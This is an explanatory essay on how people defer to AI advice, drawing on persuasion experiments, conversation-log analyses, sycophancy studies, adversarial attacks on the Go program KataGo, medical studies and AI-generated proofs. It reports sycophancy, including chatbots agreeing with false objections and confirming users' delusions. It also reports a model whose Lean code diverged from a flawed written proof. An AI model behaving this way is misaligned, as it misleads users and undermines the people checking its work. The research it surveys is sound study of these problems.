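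When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested a figure to people, the average was about £37, close to the human advisers' £36. The chatbot had adapted to the people it was advising and rarely challenged them, so its failure to change their donations is weaker evidence of their independence than it first appears. A chatbot that insisted on £97 might have changed their donations more, or they might have liked it less.

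### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AI system can also change people's minds by arguing, whatever they think of its intelligence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. One group of persuaders consisted of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

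| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The AI models' lead probably came from the volume of text they produced. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The prestige of AI alone can't explain the result, because participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

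The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far people changed their minds. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between humans and AI. The limited AI also seemed more human to participants, so the limits changed more than the number of claims. But the pattern was the same among the human persuaders, which makes the number of claims the best explanation.

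It is less clear whether participants were weighing the arguments. They may have been persuaded by a few good points that a shorter conversation would have missed. Or they may have taken the number of points as a sign that the case was strong, which is closer to deference. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations, though they found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

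In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation. The sums were tiny, but these participants gave real money, unlike those who only reported a change of opinion.

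The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Although AI was more persuasive than the experts, about half of the people who had originally opposed a proposal and discussed it with AI still did not support it straight after the conversation.

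People may talk to chatbots every day, however, and the study doesn't show whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect. It also used strangers in paid surveys, and the AI might have found it harder to beat a doctor or friend whom the participants already trusted.

### The same words with a different label

The most direct way to measure how much the source of advice matters is to keep the words the same and change the label. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice slightly lower when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much. In the study of ethical dilemmas, people preferred GPT-4's advice in 53.7 per cent of cases when they didn't know its source and 47 per cent when they did.

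Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that the content of an AI's arguments makes it convincing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. In a 2025 follow-up with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Both groups talked to the same model, and the reductions in belief did not differ significantly.

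This is good evidence that facts and arguments produced most of the effect. It doesn't show that the conversations will help everyone. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) lists the risk of reinforcing beliefs in resistant people as a question for further research.

Labels don't offer much protection against bad advice, either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. Telling people it was an AI changed neither their view of it nor its influence. More detailed warnings about flattery and its effects did change their view, but left them about as convinced that they were in the right. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved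 in a debate were more critical of its arguments. But being more critical may not change people's decisions, as the radiologists showed.

The labels in these experiments distinguish AI from people, or an ordinary AI from one with a known fault. None describes the adviser as far more intelligent than any human, so the experiments can't rule out that such a label would add authority. They do suggest that the same advice doesn't gain special authority just because it is labelled as coming from an AI.

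### When good arguments stop being good evidence

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes. It also predicts that AI may not be reliably truthful, because training it to be truthful is technically difficult. If both predictions are right, arguments could persuade people regardless of the truth, so people will have less reason to trust any belief they formed by listening to an argument, even if the belief is correct.

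Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it has lost their reason for thinking the wall is red, although it may well be. Similarly, someone might correctly believe a vaccine is safe because they heard a convincing case for it. But if a machine could have made an equally convincing case that the vaccine was dangerous, being convinced is no longer a good reason to believe either side.

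If AI could argue convincingly for almost any claim, true or false, hearing a convincing argument would provide almost no information about whether the claim was true. Suppose human advocates can make a convincing case for 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Someone who starts out undecided and hears a convincing case should then be 80 per cent sure of the claim. If AI can make a convincing case for 99 per cent of true claims and 95 per cent of false ones, the same person should be only 51 per cent sure, barely more than the 50 per cent they started with.

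The two predictions are the weak point. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI had an advantage of a few points over experts, which faded over time. That is far from being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. But the second prediction has some support. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their AI partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

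In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes a more positive view, because the models that change people's minds do it mainly with facts and evidence. That is better than flattery or threats, but it is reassuring only if the facts are true, and participants in the experiments could rarely tell whether they were.

The best reply to the argument is that people can check a case instead of judging it by how convincing it feels. They can look up its claims, ask a rival system for the opposing case, or check how often the source has been right. In the example, suppose a check passes 95 per cent of the sound cases and only 10 per cent of the unsound ones. A convincing case that passes should then make an undecided person 91 per cent sure that it is sound, which is surer than a convincing human advocate made them without a check. AI could do much of this checking, although *Preparing for the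 Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI persuasion could undermine these otherwise useful tools.

The reply works only if people use the checks and the checks are independent of the persuader. A second chatbot from the same company may repeat the first one's errors. *Sophistry on steroids?* describes some worries about persuasive AI as overblown, but its main concern is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that people draw on when they discuss important issues. *Artificial Influence* (2023) similarly raises the possibility that human beliefs will become highly correlated with those of machines if machines hold most of society's persuasive power. People might then examine every argument carefully and still make the same mistakes, because they had all heard the same arguments.

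## What records of chatbot conversations show

Records of ordinary conversations show how people treat a chatbot when the problem is their own. In the experiments, researchers chose the questions and participants knew they were in a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

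AI models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

The scale closest to the four-step argument is authority projection, which means treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or final. Users who treat Claude as a tool or a peer, and feel free to disagree with it, are graded none. Users who call Claude the expert on some subject are graded mild, those who regularly tell it that it knows better than they do are moderate, and those who submit completely to its wisdom are severe. Three other scales grade the potential for distortion. On the scale for beliefs, severe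 means that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. On the scale for actions, it means that the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

Anthropic published these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Potential distortion of beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
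| Potential distortion of value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential distortion of actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A rate of 1 in 3,900 is about 385 conversations in the sample. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would be about 26,000 conversations a day.

Even so, the rate probably overstates how often users treated Claude as an authority. Sharma and colleagues took 539 conversations flagged for moderate or severe authority projection and sorted them by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert or mentor. In the next most common group, users made themselves the master and Claude the servant, which is the opposite of what the classifier was meant to detect. Some of the other conversations were role play.

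The moderate grade describes the people step 3 is about, who regularly put the machine's judgement above their own. It has the lowest rate in the table, whereas on every other scale severe cases are the rarest. Perhaps users who assume that a chatbot knows better are harder to spot than those who call it "Master", because they have no reason to type out that assumption.

### What a transcript leaves out

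The resident who sent a chatbot photographs of the cracked stairwell wall would probably have received a grade of none for authority projection, having only asked a question, read that the crack was cosmetic and closed the window. The transcript would have been identical if the resident had then called a surveyor. The rate of authority projection therefore measures how often people openly express deference, and it misses those who accept an answer without saying so. Most of the people who followed wrong advice in the laboratory would have shown no sign of deference in a transcript either.

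The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't follow a person over time or find out what anyone did afterwards. They looked for signs within the conversation, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in about 1 in 5,600. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as likely lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

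The average also combines very different rates for different subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. Other companies' chatbots have different users and behave differently, so their rates could be much higher or lower.

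Finally, the conversations were with Claude, and a Claude model graded them. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that graded everything as mild would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones.

### Authority projection and harm

Conversations with more authority projection tended to have more potential for distortion. Among conversations where that potential was at least moderate, those with more severe authority projection more often showed signs of actual harm. Authority projection and emotional attachment to Claude had the strongest links with these signs.

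This doesn't prove that treating Claude as an authority causes harm. People in a crisis may be more likely both to submit to a chatbot and to make decisions they regret. The scales also overlap. The statement "I only trust your ethical guidance" meets the study's description of severe potential distortion of value judgements and is also a fair sign of authority projection. Part of the link may therefore come from the model scoring the same words on both scales.

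The most common cause of potentially distorted beliefs was Claude agreeing with users, whereas the popular worry is about a machine that overrules them. Users told Claude what they suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". They treated the reply as proof and based further beliefs on it. These users gave Claude a great deal of authority, but they used that authority to support what they already thought. Many of them probably became harder for other people to challenge.

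### The rise in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which might suggest that people defer more to a more intelligent system. But the rise was spread over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Conversations on risky subjects also became more common, but that can't fully explain the rise either, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have grown more comfortable sharing their problems, or different people may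 have started leaving ratings. Better models might also have produced the trend by making fewer simple mistakes. If fewer users complain about broken code, personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. The researchers couldn't tell which of these explanations were right.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or value judgements in ways that weren't true to themselves. The method partly explains this drop, because expressing regret was one of the signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training a chatbot only to earn good ratings would therefore do little to prevent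 this kind of harm.

### When the user objects

Users rarely pushed back in the conversations with potentially distorted value judgements, so those conversations offer little evidence of what happens when someone does. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. The researchers asked 14 models 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. Each model answered, received an objection and replied.

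The researchers wrote six types of objection, disputing the fact itself, the evidence, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, its right to give advice, or its responsibility for possible harm. Each type came in mild, medium and strong versions, such as "I don't think that's quite right" and "That's completely false". Not every type suited every question, which left 2,310 test cases. These produced 32,340 replies. Another AI model then classified each reply by what happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how it treated the user and what support it offered.

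The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it in 1.5 per cent. But they were accommodating towards the user in 85 per cent of replies and openly resisted in only 2 per cent. A third of replies contained an apology, and in 59 per cent of those the model still kept its claim. In one case, a simulated user disputed the year the model gave for the fall of the Berlin Wall. The model told the user that they were right, apologised and gave the same year again.

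The models referred users to an outside expert or source in 57 per cent of replies about health advice and 49 per cent of replies about legal advice, compared with 6 per cent for factual questions. This is some reassurance for anyone who expects AI systems to replace doctors and lawyers as authorities, although a referral can also be a way to avoid answering the user's objection.

More capable models weren't consistently more likely to keep their claims when challenged. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies. Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two small models of about the same size, dropped theirs in about 2 per cent and 40 per cent of replies respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers placed in their top group, kept its claim far less often than average, while Grok 4.1 kept its claim in at least 90 per cent of replies. The differences probably come more from how companies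 train their models than from how intelligent the models are.

Keeping the claim was usually correct on factual questions, since about 96 per cent of the first answers to those were right. The simulated users gave no reasons for objecting, so the study can't show whether a model would correct a mistake when someone explained it. Each user objected only once, and a person who kept arguing might have had more success.

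### When the chatbot gives way

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to yield to the user's views at the expense of the truth. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46 per cent of their answers on average. Newer models vary widely in how often they yield. For *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models factual questions along with an answer the user supposedly believed. This suggested answer always contradicted the one the model gave by itself, and was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent.

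A model that could tell good suggestions from bad ones would have adopted half of them. Opus 5 must therefore have rejected at least 58 per cent of the correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56 per cent of the wrong ones. When the same suggestions came from a source that the researchers described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted 27 per cent and Sonnet 5 adopted 98 per cent. The model that yielded less to users therefore also yielded less to trustworthy sources. Instructions to be less sycophantic also made models less willing to follow reliable sources.

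Shapira and colleagues found that the usual explanation for sycophancy, that training rewards models for pleasing people, is incomplete. Models followed a user's false belief about as often when they had been told that the user would never see the answer. They seem to give too much weight to whatever they read, including unsupported claims.

A chatbot that often gives way to users who challenge it protects useful dissent only if good objections succeed more often than bad ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that objections with no content made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. If a resident tells a chatbot that a crack in a wall looks serious and it agrees, its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the crack is serious.

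The chatbot's concession also applies only to that conversation. A neighbour who sends the same photographs an hour later may still be told that the crack is cosmetic. Nobody else hears the argument, so it isn't dissent in the sense that matters for step 4. A resident who wins the argument may even feel less need to raise the matter at the association's meeting.

Sycophancy works against one part of the popular worry, because it doesn't lead everyone to adopt the machine's view. If a chatbot only repeated what each resident already thought, their votes would be as independent as if nobody had consulted it, though a resident with no opinion would still get the chatbot's answer. However, the residents might be more certain of their views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain,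 and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent. The association would then have plenty of disagreement, but fewer residents willing to change their minds.

### Grok as a referee

On the social media platform X, users can argue with a chatbot in public by tagging Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies in the thread. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, used an AI model to sort 41,735 of these exchanges from August to November 2025 by the role Grok played. In 19 per cent, Grok was an advocate, supporting one user's side of an argument. In 12 per cent it was an adversary, taking a position against a user, and in 11 per cent it was an arbiter of disputed facts. Together these roles made up about 43 per cent of the exchanges.

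People cite chatbots to settle disputes, but they also challenge the answers. Users debated with Grok in 13.5 per cent of the exchanges and criticised its behaviour in 8 per cent. Some called it a mouthpiece for Musk, and others thought the mainstream media had captured it. Grok often defended its answers in public, and Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy, but this didn't stop some users from contradicting it.

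It is harder to tell how many arguments Grok ended. More than half of its replies got no response, which could mean that people accepted the answer or that hardly anyone read it. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that started the threads had a median of about 39,000. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 77 per cent of users in an earlier sample, from spring 2025, had called on Grok only once.

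However, Grok was often the only public check on a post. X also has Community Notes, corrections that users write and that appear once enough people with different views rate them as helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about and found that only 3.3 per cent displayed a note, so readers who doubted Grok's answer usually had no note to compare it with.

People who asked Grok to check a claim on X might well have got a different answer from another chatbot. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million posts asking Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot on X, for a fact-check. When both rated the same post, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, and in 14 per cent of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers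 agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time.

Political loyalty also affected which chatbot people used and whether they believed it. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

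## Fields where machines already outperform experts

Professional Go players have known since 2016 that a program can beat them, so they are a good group to study for signs of deference to a superior machine. Doctors and mathematicians have had systems that outperform them for less time, and only for parts of their work. These professionals vary widely in how they respond when a machine contradicts them, and the machine's ability explains only some of the variation.

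### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, it made a move so unusual that some professional commentators thought it was a mistake. Within a few years, people could run superhuman Go programs at home.

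*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better human decision. Decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were absent from earlier records, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

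About 40 per cent of the players' moves matched the program's choice. Some of these matches weren't copying, because in many positions the best move is obvious to any professional. But a player can also imitate a program's general style without choosing its exact move. Tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that memorising the program's moves doesn't fully explain the players' improvement. The rise in new moves is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the first professional to copy a move from a program would count as having played something new.

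Players can't consult a program during official games, so their moves show what they have learnt from it, not whether they would defer to it. In training, a player who doubts a program's suggestion can try another move and see within seconds how the program would counter it. Being able to check suggestions this way may be why strong programs seem to have made professionals better rather than more passive, though the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to programs.

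### A blind spot in a superhuman program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest free Go programs. The program learnt to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacking program otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can easily beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learnt the trick and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack could still succeed when KataGo ran ten million steps of search before each move.

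KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but the researchers trained another attacker that made KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. The new attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 search steps per move. The researchers also found an attack that makes KataGo give away two stones. The extra training seems to have made the ring attack harder and may have narrowed its range, but did not remove the weakness.

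A win rate is an average over ordinary play, where opponents rarely try to create a ring. If a ring arose by accident in one game in 10,000, a program that lost all those games could still win 99.99 per cent overall. A player who thinks KataGo has made a mistake in an ordinary game is therefore probably wrong. But KataGo's record showed only that its usual opponents hadn't found a serious weakness. People with a lot of computing power found one by deliberately searching for it, and an amateur could then use it to beat KataGo.

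### Doctors and AI advice

Medical studies have found experts both ignoring good advice and following bad advice. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, 50 US doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using prompts the researchers had written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

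Some of the doctors who had GPT-4 may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it. Others may have asked narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case, so they never got its best answer. Only the first group would have relied too little on advice they had received.

In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw an AI system's predictions alongside chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of them, but on average its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work together.

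Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite problem the same year in a study where 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Because these figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, they overstate the harm. Still, radiologists with years of training often failed to reject a wrong grade for an image in front of them.

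Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve this. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, released before peer review, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such training diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others.

Doctors may also lose some of the skill they need to disagree with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent after its introduction. The study compared results over time, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is the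 opposite of what happened in Go, where players improved after AI surpassed them.

A Go player quickly learns whether an objection was any good, but a radiologist who overrules an AI may have to wait for a biopsy or a later scan, and another department may receive the result. Without a quick check, doctors have to go by how confident they are in their own reading. That would explain why the same profession rejects good advice and accepts bad advice. It would also explain why senior radiologists gave in less often, since they had better grounds for trusting themselves even though the image was no easier to check.

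### Erdős problem 1196

A mathematical proof, unlike a diagnosis, should contain everything a reader needs to check it. In 2026 mathematicians had to decide how to handle many proofs by AI systems. One of the first to attract wide attention solved a problem that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed in 1966, listed as number 1196 in an online catalogue of Erdős's problems.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, and so do all the prime numbers. For each member n, calculate 1/(n log n), using the natural logarithm, and add up the results. The three mathematicians conjectured that if every member of the set A is at least x, then

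Σ 1/(n log n) ≤ 1 + o(1)

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier result, which Jared Lichtman published in 2023, left a gap of about 40 per cent to the conjectured limit, according to heise online's *Creative solution*.

Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open Erdős problem and no other information, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that the model found a proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up in another 30. According to Nature, people who had tried the problem before began by restating it in terms of probability theory, but the model worked with the original wording.

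Mathematicians checked the proof and then developed it. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, wrote on a public forum that it revealed a previously undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, a kind of random process. In May, he and seven others released *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), which explains the method and uses it to prove a second conjecture from 1966. Price was a co-author, as was Lichtman, whose record the machine had just beaten. The model's reputation may have encouraged experts to read the proof, but they accepted it because the argument was correct.

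### What a check in Lean establishes

This approach depends on having enough experts to read the proofs. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web reported that month that many came with a proof in Lean, and that OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. At one week per manuscript, a single specialist would need almost 14 years to check them all.

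Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. It checks only the statement written in the code, so people still have to confirm that this is the statement they meant to prove. They also have to make sure that the code contains no extra assumptions and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author skip a step.

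Even then, the check applies only to the code, not to any accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 rather than 1 when x is 0. When they asked for a Lean version, the model corrected the mistake and returned code that passed the check. Anyone who took the check as confirmation of the written proof would have accepted a faulty argument.

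Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer method can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose into code in every case, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether a program will finish. As with Turing's result, this doesn't rule out good translations in many particular cases. But it means people who want to rely on the written argument still have to read it.

### The Navier–Stokes claims

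The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly under these equations. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the smooth motion can break down. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

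Mathematicians thought the 166-page proof was technically correct but couldn't learn much from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans". Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

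Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the code needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

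The Clay Institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it planned to take its time reviewing the solution. Under its rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Its proof lets an outside force push the fluid. The official problem allows this, but the version without a force remained open.

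On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page, AI-assisted paper that claims to settle that version too. An important step depends on a file of numerical data that they hadn't released as of late November, so nobody outside the team could fully check the result.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution, and is also a Millennium Prize Problem. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

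The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, also accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), these programs worked from an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

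Experts relied on Lean and on the people who had vetted the statement, not on Claude's intelligence or Alpöge's reputation, when they accepted an answer that no human being had read in full. Their acceptance was therefore less deferential than it looks. Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, provided the others don't share it. The mathematician James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

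Mathematicians went on arguing, but mostly about what mathematics is for and who deserves credit, which Lean can't settle. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Alpöge admitted that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". The Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award him the prize, and its president noted that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

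### Does the cost of checking predict deference?

If experts deferred to AI systems mainly because of their ability, they would accept the strongest systems' answers most readily. If the effort of checking mattered more, they would treat answers from equally strong systems differently depending on how easily they could test them. The two claims of 20 November are close to a natural experiment, because Alpöge worked on both with the help of AI and released them on the same day, but only one came with everything outsiders needed to check it.

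| Answer | How others could check it | How experts responded |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | They could run the complete public code | They certified it within a day |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | They had a paper but not a necessary data file | They could not yet confirm it |
| Yang–Mills, before 10 November | Only a committee had access | Others had doubts |
| Yang–Mills, after 10 November | They could run the public code, but had no written proof | The committee accepted the result |
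| A Go program's suggested move | They could play on and watch the result | They learnt from it and also tried new moves |
| An AI reading of an X-ray or mammogram | They often had to order more tests or wait | They underrelied in one study and overrelied in another |

The third and fourth rows concern a single proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof secret while a committee of five outside physicists assessed it, and Hindustan Times reported doubts about how seriously to take the claim. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied after confirming that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning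 fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members also wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The model's ability was the same on both dates, but by the second date independent experts had checked the code.

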